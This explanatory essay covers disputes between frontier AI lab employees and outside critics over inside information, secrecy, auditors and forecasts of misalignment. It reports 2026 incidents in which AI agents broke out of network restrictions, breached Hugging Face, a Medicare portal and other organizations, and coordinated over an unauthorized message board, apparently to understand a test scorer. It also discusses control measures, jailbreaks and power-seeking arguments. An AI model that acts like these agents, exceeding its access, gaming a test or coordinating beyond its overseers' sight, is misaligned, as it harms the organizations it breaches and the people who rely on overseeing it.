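# Insider objections to outside critics of frontier AI labs

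## Who the insiders and the outside critics are, and what they dispute

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Each employs people to keep its models from doing harm while competing with the others to make its models more powerful. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI have publicly called this a contradiction, or at least a reason for distrust. Much of the reply from lab employees and their defenders concerns what these critics know, what they ask for and how they talk.

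An insider is someone who currently works for a frontier lab, in this dispute most often on safety. An outside critic does not work for a frontier lab and publicly faults the labs' conduct, their existence, or the choice to work for them. Many outsiders defend the labs. Many people on both sides know one another through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Much of the argument has taken place on the movement's online forum and on LessWrong, a related discussion site.

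Even the word "lab" is contested. In *Stop calling them labs*, forum contributor sawyer (2025) objected that it makes large companies sound like harmless research groups. These firms contain labs, sawyer acknowledged, but as a whole they are technology companies. Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public has since strengthened the point. It came just before a November 2026 protest at the company's San Francisco offices, described in Africanews' *US* (2026), which also mentions that OpenAI has reportedly put off its own flotation until 2027. Both sides still use "lab" in most of what they write.

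### What the safety staff do

Some of the work concerns harms that models can cause today. The rest concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The worry is that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, might pursue goals of its own and nobody could then stop it.

Rohin Shah has researched AI safety since 2017 and heads Google DeepMind's team for the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human ability in all areas). In an interview with Robert Wiblin on 4 December 2025, he said that before a launch, DeepMind tests whether the model will help someone write a suicide note or incite violence, and holds the model back if the results are bad enough. After a launch, he said, staff can adjust filters that sit outside the model. For the medium term, he expects to base the case for Gemini's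 safety, at least when the company uses it internally, on "control", which means monitoring and other safeguards meant to work even if the model is misaligned.

Shah's team has plenty of ideas but struggles to put them into practice. Gemini is a single set of model weights (the numbers that training produces), and it has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to fluency in many languages. A change that improves safety can make any of the others worse. Shah therefore wants more people who will get obvious, useful improvements into the product, and fewer who want to write clever papers about ideal ones. He also thinks company safety teams are probably the biggest influence on what is done technically to make AI systems safe, which several of the critics deny.

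### Four things critics ask for

Some critics ask people not to work at a frontier lab, even on safety. Joe Rogero always says no when software engineers ask him whether to take such jobs. He thinks most safety work at the labs enables or excuses the training of more powerful models and leaves the hard problems of alignment unsolved. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, adds that techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help a lab turn them into products, and that looking serious about safety helps it recruit idealists, lobby politicians and win customers. Holly Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, tells lab staff to quit. She argues that one recruit cannot influence a company of a thousand people with duties to its investors, and that the company will influence the recruit instead. In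 2016 she favoured putting safety-minded people into OpenAI. She says she changed her mind when ChatGPT arrived, as the product became extremely valuable and the race was clearly on.

This is the most personal of the four requests, and people both inside and outside the labs have opposed it. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and advertises lab jobs, told Ellen that it disagreed with him and that a lab job, sometimes even one that doesn't involve safety work, can be the best step for some of its readers.

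A second group wants the labs to behave better. Mikhail Samin, who runs two small AI governance non-profits, argued in November 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had broken their safety promises, and he asked its employees to consider pressing for stronger governance. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *AI Lab Watch*, graded the companies on safety and examined their policies and test reports in 2024 and 2025. He opened *Asks for Anthropic*, a list of nearly twenty requests, by calling Anthropic the best frontier lab on safety; he wrote to the company because he thought it was the most likely to listen. He wanted it to let outside auditors test models before release and publish their findings, to be more open about its security, and to stop opposing good regulation. He also gave it credit, for instance for the 8% of staff who, by the company's count in May 2024, worked in security-related areas. Two and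 a half days later he added a note saying that the list was fine but that publishing it had been a poor use of everyone's attention.

Pause campaigners want frontier development to stop, at least for a time. On 14 November 2026 about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco while allied groups met in some twenty cities, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. The organisers, Stop The AI Race, wanted the US and Chinese presidents to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. Hundreds marched in London that month with Pause AI UK, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes one marcher who wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems until people can do it safely. These crowds are small, but the cause has found allies outside the AI safety community. Irreplaceable's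 *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists National Nurses United, Public Citizen and the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, among its partners for a protest on 20 October 2026. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covers that day's rally at OpenAI, where protesters demanded a freeze on rapid development and better regulation from Congress.

Few of these campaigners expect one company to stop by itself. According to enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race*, Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer at the San Francisco rally, said that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. A lab executive could accept this reasoning, from which Davis concluded that only a treaty would work. Elmore wrote in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* in June 2025 that PauseAI, the campaign she left her job to pursue, does not advocate unilateral pauses either.

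Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ask insiders to accept a more basic claim, that current methods will fail. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the claim in its title. They argue that because modern AI systems are grown through training rather than designed part by part, nobody can ensure what goals a superintelligent one would have, and its developers would get no second attempt. If they are right, even a more careful lab using these methods would cause a disaster. They propose a political remedy, and La Nación reports that in May 2026 MIRI published a draft international agreement modeled on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

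These groups overlap. Elmore campaigns for a pause and tells lab staff to resign. Soares joined the November rally in Washington. Samin wants better conduct from Anthropic and also thinks the world needs a capacity for global regulation of AI. Stein-Perlman, however, has written that a responsible developer should not pause unilaterally, but should talk openly about the risks and about what it would do in different circumstances. An insider who treats "the critics" as a single group will therefore answer some of them on points they never made.

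### Insiders disagree too

Shah has built a career on preventing catastrophic misalignment, but he does not expect it by default. He told Wiblin that the arguments for it make it only plausible. One of his reasons concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. As of late 2025, those tasks lasted a week at most. He expects such training to produce models that grab short-term reward, and he sees little in it that would produce the long-term ambitions a model would need to seek power over people. He has also examined the published cases of models that lie and scheme, and finds that most do not resemble a competent system pursuing an ambitious goal of its own.

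He spoke about seven months before July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yeni Şafak lists the episode among those that preceded the London march. It shows that agents can do serious damage, but whether it is evidence against Shah's view depends on what the agents were trying to do. Breaking in to get a better test score would be the sort of short-term grab he predicted.

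Joe Carlsmith is far more pessimistic, but he joined a lab anyway. He worked full-time from 2019 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, eventually leading the team that investigated its main assumptions about AI. He also wrote long reports on AI systems that seek power or deceive their makers. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's "constitution", which sets out how the model should behave. In his announcement of the move, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the probability that AI destroys the entire future of the human species in double digits. He thinks nobody, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company try given what is known now.

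Carlsmith explains his move to Anthropic by arguing that frontier companies are unusually well placed to do certain useful things, such as research on the most advanced models, sharing evidence of danger and supporting the right regulation, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He judges that these benefits outweigh the harm the company does by adding to the race, but admits he is less sure of this than he would like. He adds that even if the company did more harm than good, working there could still be right if his own work did good. He also supports "capability restraint", meaning efforts to slow or halt frontier development, especially through coordination and enforcement. One reader commented that the post read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Elmore's one-word verdict was "Sellout", according to the journalist Mordechai Rorvig, whom Elmore quotes in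 *Read "The moral critic of the AI industry"*.

Dario Amodei differs from other insiders because, as Anthropic's chief executive, he has a large say in what the company does. Before co-founding Anthropic in 2021, he worked at OpenAI on early GPT models, the forerunners of ChatGPT. Carlsmith cites that work as an example of how Anthropic's researchers have sped up AI. Ellen makes the same charge at length in *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025) and concludes that the company has failed by the standard that justified its founding. Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee, and Ellen, one of the company's harshest critics, agree that its researchers have sped up AI but disagree about what follows from that.

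Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from AI is closer to that of the protesters outside his employer's offices than to Shah's. He and Elmore disagree about whether someone with that estimate should work inside the company or against it, and about whether anyone inside can change its course.

### What the objections are aimed at

Insiders and their defenders raise seven main objections, two of which concern the critics' competence. The first is that critics lack inside information, so they judge decisions without knowing the reasons for them. The second is that critics have not built the systems they criticize, so they misjudge what is hard and what is easy.

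Three more concern what the critic proposes:

- Critics ask for safety practices that labs cannot adopt, because the methods do not exist yet or would upset too much else.
- Asking labs to stop is unrealistic, because a lab that stops alone gives the lead to its rivals.
- A safety researcher who resigns makes room for someone less careful.

The remaining two objections are about tone. Insiders argue that harsh criticism damages the credibility of AI safety with the people its advocates need to persuade, and that hostility drives lab staff out of the discussion.

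In practice, insiders raise objections to what critics ask for together with objections to engaging with critics. When Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee who teaches his colleagues introductory courses on AGI safety, responded to Stein-Perlman's *Asks for Anthropic*, he wrote that many of the requests were impossible to implement, that confidentiality makes public discussion exhausting, and that a loud minority makes the AI safety community the most hostile place he spends time in. Only the first point bears on whether Anthropic should do what Stein-Perlman asked, since hostility, even if real, is not a reason to refuse.

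Owen Cotton-Barratt is more sympathetic to Elmore, but his reply to her mixes the same two kinds of objection. He objected to her proposal, calling her advice to quit overstated and probably harmful if people take it literally. He also objected to her manner, complaining that she used rhetorical force to push readers towards a view when she could have given them information to judge with. He could have held either objection without the other.

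An objection to a critic's competence, proposal or manner therefore doesn't count against the other two. Competence is the hardest of the three to separate, because readers have to take some claims on trust. Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic to publish the agreement behind its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with the power to choose some of the company's directors, and a reader can see why an outsider would want to read it without ever having trained a model. Yudkowsky and Soares make a technical forecast about machines that do not exist yet. Few readers can check that forecast, so what the forecasters know matters more to them. Even then, a gap in a critic's experience shows only that the critic could easily be wrong, and an insider who wants to show that the critic is wrong has to identify the mistake.

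## The objection that critics lack inside information

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the Anthropic employee who called many of Stein-Perlman's requests impossible, also answered Samin's November 2025 post. He wrote that he had a lot of non-public information, which he did not specify, and that it pointed in very different directions from what Samin had cited. He added that he knew some of Samin's sources had lied about Anthropic before.

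The objection is that judging a lab's conduct requires facts about its decisions, tests and unreleased models, and that outsiders' judgements deserve little weight because they lack these facts. An insider can strengthen the argument by adding that when a lab does something that looks bad, the best reason for it may be confidential, such as a security threat or a negotiation with a government. Outsiders then see the act without the reason, and they blame the lab more often than they would if they knew everything.

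A critic rarely needs every kind of inside information. To find out whether a model will help someone make a weapon, a critic needs to use the model, ideally without its usual safeguards. To find out whether a company dropped a promise, the critic needs the old and new versions of the relevant document. To show that an executive lied, the critic needs to know what the executive believed at the time, usually from emails, meetings or people who were there. A critic's lack of one kind of access therefore weakens only the claims that require that access.

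### The exchange over Samin's post

Anyone could check some of Samin's claims against public documents, while others were about private conversations and motives. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, complained that he often could not tell Samin's evidence from his inferences. Ngo gave six examples after Samin asked for one.

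Ngo questioned, for example, Samin's claim that Anthropic is now basically as focused on commercializing its products as OpenAI. He granted that this sounds plausible, since both companies sell products. But they might differ greatly in how many staff work on products, how executives spend their time, how they divide their computing power, or how much prestige commercial work carries compared with alignment research. Ngo did not know whether Samin had inside knowledge of these things or was only making the plausible version of the claim.

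This is the strongest form of the objection, because Ngo names the missing facts and explains how they could change the answer. Samin could have made a narrower claim that needed no internal figures. Elsewhere in the post, Samin quotes Anthropic's statement, from the release of Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, that it was pushing the boundaries of AI capabilities.

Another of Ngo's examples concerns Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who works on policy. Clark had said that New York's RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of frontier models, could expose smaller companies to multi-million-dollar fines. Samin pointed out that the bill covered only models trained with more than $100 million of computing power, which excludes almost everyone except the frontier labs, and added that Clark would have known this. Any reader can look up the threshold, but it is harder to establish what Clark knew, and Samin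 gave no direct evidence of it. The complaint is fair even without that claim, because an executive who misdescribes a bill in public has made a serious mistake even if he believed what he wrote.

Ngo also thinks that people outside the labs underestimate how much lab leaders have to handle, and how easily a broadly trustworthy leader can fail at some of it. He may well be right, and this could innocently explain some broken promises. But someone deciding whether to rely on a lab's next promise needs to know how often it keeps them, whatever the reason. Ngo said that the AI safety community had more often erred by trusting labs naively, and that he did not know how to balance this against the opposite mistake. Rather than asking critics to keep quiet, he wanted Samin to make fewer claims, support each one well, and discuss separately what to infer from them.

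Samin's use of unnamed sources raises a different difficulty. He reported that in December 2024 Clark had pressed a member of Congress for a federal law that would override state AI laws. A commenter answered that nobody could evaluate this without more context, since the congressman might already have had such a plan and raised it with Clark. Samin reasonably withheld his sources' names to protect them, but his readers, like Hatfield-Dodds's, have not seen evidence that someone else has. One reader told Hatfield-Dodds that comments like his amount to a request to defer to his judgement, and the same is true of what Samin reports from anonymous sources.

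Readers were much better able to check the rest of the post, and one of them, Daniel Filan, caught a mistake without needing confidential information. Samin had originally quoted an Anthropic employee as saying in early 2023 that the company wanted to stay near the front in capabilities without leading. Filan pointed out that the words were another person's recollection of what the employee had said. Samin checked, removed the quotation and apologized.

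### What outsiders can learn from documents

Shah agrees that judging a lab takes detailed knowledge. He said in his 80,000 Hours interview that AI requires a lot of nuance and that people need many facts on the ground even to know what to check. Yet his favourite scorecard of the companies is AI Lab Watch, which Stein-Perlman built from public material. Stein-Perlman reads the companies' governance documents and the reports they publish with new models, picks out individual sentences, and works out what each company did and did not do. Shah praised the scorecard's "incredible attention to detail" and said he believes at least some of its conclusions, which he can't usually say of other scorecards.

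This concession is significant because Shah has the inside information that Stein-Perlman lacks and can compare the inside and outside views. But it is limited, because Shah was not sure that the scorecard was doing any good yet. He thought it could if the companies accepted it as legitimate and competed for the top score. He also noted that one man ran it, perhaps half-time, so his favourite scorecard would last only as long as that man found it worth doing. Shah said that if he had to change careers, doing more work of this kind would be one of his top two choices.

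Stein-Perlman is more confident in his facts than in his grades. In AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*, he says he rebuilt the scorecard from scratch and started a companion site on how companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, which he believed was nearly the only analysis of those tests. But in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he admitted that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then had so many numbers, he said they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. A lab employee who disputes an overall grade may be disputing how much weight Stein-Perlman gives to security or to testing, and more inside information would not settle that disagreement.

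Public documents are also enough to test whether a company has supported its own claims. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an outside critic recalls that the companies used to say their models had no dangerous capabilities. The critic replied at the time that their published test reports did not support this for biology. The critic needed only the reports to say this, because the claim was that the evidence was inadequate, not that the models were dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI later said that their most powerful models might be able to give extremists substantial help with biological weapons. This doesn't prove that the earlier models were dangerous, but it makes the earlier demand for better evidence look sensible.

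Documents can also show when a company drops a commitment. In October 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to define the tests for each new level of danger before it trained models at the level below. The version it issued a year later omitted the promise, and Anthropic's announcement did not mention the change. According to Samin and one of his readers, an outside reporter and a commenter with no connection to the company noticed. Staff who had worked on the policy presumably knew already, but the public learned of the change from outsiders who compared the two versions.

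This kind of checking is becoming harder. Once the four companies conceded that their models might be dangerous, they based their case for safety on two barriers. Classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's output, are supposed to block harmful answers, and security is supposed to stop extremists from stealing the model weights. Reading reports, as the critic did with the old ones, would not have been enough to check these barriers. An outsider can probe the classifiers by using the product, but can't test a company's defences against theft without permission.

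Shah gave another reason to think outsiders are not so badly placed to judge how dangerous AI is in general. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about AI risk and ask what had changed their minds. With perhaps one exception, he said, they named some improvement in capabilities, such as GPT-4. The public could also see how good GPT-4 was. If public evidence persuaded the insiders, critics who have seen the same evidence can't be missing much of the case for worry. This argument weakens as labs do more with unreleased models, and Shah thinks a misaligned model could more easily cause trouble inside a company than outside it.

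### What employees do not know

Working for a lab does not give a person all the relevant facts. Under Samin's post, one commenter who was broadly sympathetic to Anthropic observed that most of its safety-minded employees spend their time doing their jobs, not working out, for example, what should happen to a state bill. The commenter said they would need a long time to learn enough to second-guess their leaders usefully. The commenter offered this as a reason for staff not to press the leadership, but it is just as good a reason not to treat an employee's approval of the company's lobbying as expert testimony.

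Shah told Wiblin that the team he runs has an advisory role. If he thinks a model should not launch, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan, and if she agrees, she takes the recommendation one step higher. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule them. Shah does not see this as a defect, since he considers it his job to give decision-makers the right information. But it means that even the head of the team may give one of many reasons for a decision without knowing which one settled it.

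Employees do have better access to a lab's deliberations than outsiders. Ray Arnold, who had talked to several Anthropic employees, wrote that they described meetings and online channels where staff asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive, probing questions and got answers they found compelling. Arnold worried that a leader might be good at giving smart people false reassurance. His example was Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor who had come away from talking to Amodei believing that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Some employees told Arnold that this had never been an explicit commitment. Arnold listed several explanations, from a misunderstanding by Moskovitz to a deliberate lie by Amodei, and did not claim to know which was right. One was that Amodei had meant what Moskovitz heard and later changed his mind. If any of the others was right, an investor with direct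 access to Amodei had a false impression of the company's strategy.

Another of Samin's readers argued that Anthropic's staff have probably heard good explanations for each incident in the post, but would also have heard them if the leaders had drifted from their mission and were using information only they had to convince everyone else that they had not. A different commenter found a coordinated deception extremely implausible, partly because Anthropic employs many of the sort of people who left OpenAI in protest. The commenter thought it more likely that leaders had biased beliefs, reported events in self-serving ways without noticing, or lost track of things in a large organization. These explanations reflect better on Anthropic, but if leaders report selectively without realizing it, their staff will not know what has been left out either.

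The objection applies to praise as well as blame. Hatfield-Dodds may know things about particular decisions that would refute Samin. Someone who works in a different part of Anthropic and trusts the leadership doesn't know those things. If lacking them disqualifies Samin from judging the company, it disqualifies that employee too.

### Who keeps the information secret

The critics' main reply is that the labs created this information gap by choosing what to publish, so a lab that faults critics for not knowing the rest is relying on its own secrecy. In the discussion of *Asks for Anthropic*, one critic said they had been told many times that some decision "wouldn't seem so bad if you knew what was happening behind the scenes". The critic conceded that the hidden facts might improve their view of the company. But the people who said this could never reveal those facts, and the critic thought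 it sketchy to ask people to trust a possibly dangerous project on that basis. A second commenter said that this pattern had led them, and many others, to give up on corporate self-governance and look to governments.

The labs answer that some secrecy protects everyone. Shah said that tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons involve dangerous information, and that many outside evaluators probably don't guard their computers as well as Google does. Shah also said that companies may have good reason to keep their algorithmic advances secret, because rivals who obtained them could race faster, and each additional person who learns a secret makes a leak more likely. Hatfield-Dodds raised the same worry about outsiders who test models before release. Some would want a version without the usual refusals, and criminals could use a leaked password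 to it. He said that unauthorized sharing or theft of access had already led to serious abuse.

To show what working under confidentiality is like, he also asked readers to imagine a long conversation about AI risk in which they could not reveal anything they had learned from LessWrong and needed a separate public source for every claim and piece of jargon. He shows his comments to several colleagues before posting them. A commenter who works on policy agreed that people who have never worked under strict confidentiality radically underestimate how hard it is.

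These are good reasons to keep some things secret, such as instructions for making a pathogen and the details of how a company trains its models. It is hard to see how they justify withholding the agreement behind Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which sets out who can change the trust's powers. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an outside critic asked Anthropic to publish the agreement and announce any changes to it. The critic claimed only that outsiders could not tell whether the trust was powerless, not that it was, or that it ought to have as much power as possible. An insider can't fairly dismiss that uncertainty as uninformed, since Anthropic could resolve it by releasing the document. Anthropic's past use of non-disparagement agreements, some of which former staff could not even mention, is harder still to defend as protection for the public.

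An individual employee who can't explain a decision without consulting several colleagues deserves some patience. But the company employs people whose job is to explain its decisions, and it can give them permission to do so.

### Who knew what in 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI agents at two labs broke into other organizations' systems. These cases are a rough test of how much insiders knew that outsiders did not, and which side that information would have helped.

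| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; detailed reports followed on 26 August |
| OpenAI agents gain access to a Medicare portal | June | August | OpenAI told the government on 10 September |
| Anthropic models breach three organizations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |

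Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to dates in OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage of it. During those four days, an OpenAI employee who relied on inside knowledge to assure people that the company's agents were safely contained would have been wrong. The company's records contained the relevant facts, but nobody had yet put them together.

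OpenAI was also slow to find out about the access to a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Neither the company nor its critics knew about it from June until August. OpenAI found out in August, and the government found out on 10 September. In late September, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* that OpenAI had publicly disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites over the summer. A company may need some weeks to investigate a breach and close the hole before disclosing it. But telling a government agency that someone has been in its systems is more urgent than telling the public, because the agency has to protect itself.

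Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the tests dated back to April, and a malicious software package made by one of the models had run on 15 systems. One of the three models was internal, so no outsider could have discovered its behaviour by using Anthropic's products.

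These cases strongly support the claim that outsiders lack important facts, but not the suggestion that those facts would make critics think better of the labs. Someone who judged Anthropic in June, or OpenAI in early September, on public information alone would have judged them too kindly. Incidents are a biased sample, because a lab has to disclose a break-in sooner or later, while a confidential reason that would excuse an unpopular decision might never come out. But an insider who wants readers to assume that hidden facts are mostly reassuring now has to explain why these weren't.

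### What evaluators get to see

Shah prefers third-party evaluators, independent organizations that test a lab's models or inspect its practices, to every other outside check. He said they can spend a long time learning how a company works without acquiring its employees' biases, and can publish a report with the dangerous parts removed. He wants a few outsiders to know a great deal, which would answer the objection without making all the information public. When Wiblin compared this to how central banks supervise commercial banks, with experts who talk constantly with each bank and have access to its books, Shah said it was almost exactly the model he would want.

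The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of what such access can achieve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* on 26 August 2026, the same day as OpenAI's own report. METR could examine what the agents had done, how they had reasoned and what they had sent one another. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying more to understand how their test's scorer worked than to steal the answers.

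That motive fits Shah's prediction that models will pursue short-term reward. Neither his defenders nor his critics could have established it from public documents, and an assurance from OpenAI alone would have been less convincing than METR's report. Both sides can use evidence like this report, but it came after the event, and METR could examine the agents' records only because OpenAI let it.

Pre-release access can also fall short when testers cannot properly check the final version of a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards, and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had verified. A jailbreak is a way of getting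 a model to do what its safeguards forbid. AISI could not properly test that final version, even though its staff had the skills and the government's trust, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

In a reply to Stein-Perlman, Hatfield-Dodds explained why "let auditors in" is harder to carry out than it sounds. There were no established auditors or auditing standards for AI safety at the time. A lab needs a way to choose among applicants if dozens of organizations apply. It also has to decide what access to give and whether an evaluator's security is good enough to prevent leaks. The lab and the evaluator then have to agree on who may say what about the results, since the evaluator might care about different harms or tolerate less risk. Stein-Perlman had already said he did not see why it should be burdensome to give testers ordinary access, a version of the model that doesn't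 refuse requests, and control over the safeguards, without much help from the lab's staff. For that limited request, only Hatfield-Dodds's concern about leaks seems a serious obstacle.

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). On 29 September both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

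An embedded evaluator could see, before an incident, the deliberations that outsiders almost never see. How far this would answer the critics depends on terms that the promises leave open. If the evaluator can publish nothing without the lab's consent, outsiders would have to trust them as they would any other insider. An evaluator whom the lab can dismiss at will also has a reason to soften criticism. Shah would add that a company can always get out of a promise it has made in a blog post. He preferred to judge labs by what they do, which here means whom they admit, what they show them, and whether the evaluators are free to report bad news.

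## The objection that critics have not built the systems they judge

An evaluator could read every document a lab holds and still misjudge its models because they lack experience training models themselves. This objection is about skill, so greater openness would not answer it. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how easily clean-sounding stories turn out to be wrong.

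Amodei was responding to pessimists who argue that a model trained on many kinds of tasks, from proving theorems to designing drugs, will learn to seek power because power helps with almost all of them. The model would seek power either as a habit or as a step in its plans, and would go on doing so in the real world at people's expense. Amodei complains that pessimists mistake this vague argument about incentives for definitive proof. He says that how models generalize from millions of training environments has repeatedly proved mysterious, and that after more than a decade of working with AI he distrusts predictions from first principles.

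Sam Altman has raised a similar objection to Yudkowsky, calling him "a little bit of a prophet of doom" who is too far from the details of the technology. The podcaster Liron Shapira played a clip of the remarks in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*.

Builders learn things that are hard to learn any other way. In a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Amodei recalled inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback with Paul Christiano and other colleagues at OpenAI. The method uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its behaviour. It did not work on the small language models of the time, and he says they built GPT-2 and GPT-3 to study it at a larger scale. Shah learned a similar lesson when safety fixes upset unrelated parts of Gemini.

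A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. To show that outsiders are less well calibrated than insiders, Amodei would need a record of forecasts from both groups, and he doesn't offer one. He relies on his own experience and on his view that practice has undermined an assumption in the pessimists' argument.

### Whether an AI needs a single goal

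Amodei writes that Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from the text they first train on, and that later training seems mostly to select among these. This is messier than the assumption that a powerful AI will single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal.

Yudkowsky answered, in a reply quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, that the number of goals makes no difference. He said that a superintelligence that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred things, would produce the same results as one that wanted only paperclips. Writers use a single goal because it makes the example easier to explain. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI but was speaking for himself, told Shapira that anyone with three goals can put them in one sentence and call them one goal.

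This answers only half of Amodei's point. He also doubts that models will pursue goals in a "clean, consequentialist manner", choosing whatever action best achieves the goal. Training can teach a model how to do a task as well as what to achieve, so it might have habits that keep it from seizing power even where that would help. Shapira replied that any system capable of the feats Amodei predicts must be able to rank plans by how likely they are to work, and will know that some of the most effective ones are ugly. Mowshowitz expects the psychological complexity of today's models to fade as they improve, because he sees it as a way of coping with limitations.

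Anthropic's experiments can't settle this, because the pessimists are talking about systems more capable than any it had tested. Mowshowitz has no such system to point to either, and supports his prediction by comparing AI to people who become very advanced in a narrow field. Stewart is right that everyone needs some theory to predict what unseen models will be like from the ones people have seen. Amodei's experience is a good guide to next year's model, but a weaker one to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

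If AI behaviour is as hard to predict as Amodei says, reassuring stories about it deserve as much suspicion as frightening ones. He partly accepts this. He thinks the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability is dangerous even if nobody can say exactly how it would go wrong. But he also says humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully, which is a forecast about the same unpredictable systems.

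### The "doomers" of July 2025

Amodei gave the interview about GPT-2 and GPT-3 on Alex Kantrowitz's Big Technology Podcast. Fortune (2025) dates the interview to 30 July. In it he described "doomers" as people who say they know there is no way to build AI safely, and said he had looked at their arguments and found them "gobbledygook". He thought it made sense that models could endanger humanity, but the idea that anyone could "kind of logically prove" there was no way to make them safe seemed like nonsense to him. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* notes that he was equally harsh about business leaders who dismiss safety concerns and want ten years without regulation. He called both positions "intellectually and morally unserious".

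The best-known pessimists do not claim that safe AI is impossible in principle. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work. His book with Soares is about current methods. Stewart puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at 60 to 90%, and at over 90% if someone built it with today's methods. Most of his optimism comes from the possibility that people won't. He told Shapira that he would just be relaxing if he thought disaster was inevitable.

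Amodei's description does fit some people, such as Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has published what he says are proofs that alignment is impossible. The description also comes closer to fitting Yudkowsky if Amodei meant only that nobody can prove today's kind of model unsafe, since Yudkowsky thinks building superintelligence with today's methods would be fatal. But Amodei named nobody, and a listener could easily mistake his answer to the most extreme claim for an answer to the more common one.

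In the same interview, Amodei said he would want to slow down a lot if models advanced by another few years while alignment techniques stayed as they were in 2025. He and Yudkowsky therefore agree that those techniques were not good enough for much more powerful systems. They disagree about whether the labs will find better ones in time, and Amodei's long experience in alignment research is relevant to that question.

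### Doing the work and understanding it

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it competently. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they argue that a person can gain interactional expertise through long immersion in practitioners' talk, and can then make technical judgements as good as a practitioner's. They tested the idea on blind people, who have spent their lives hearing others talk about seeing. They expected to find a point at which this was no substitute for sight, and were surprised not to find one. They still call the strongest version of the idea a bold conjecture that may be wrong.

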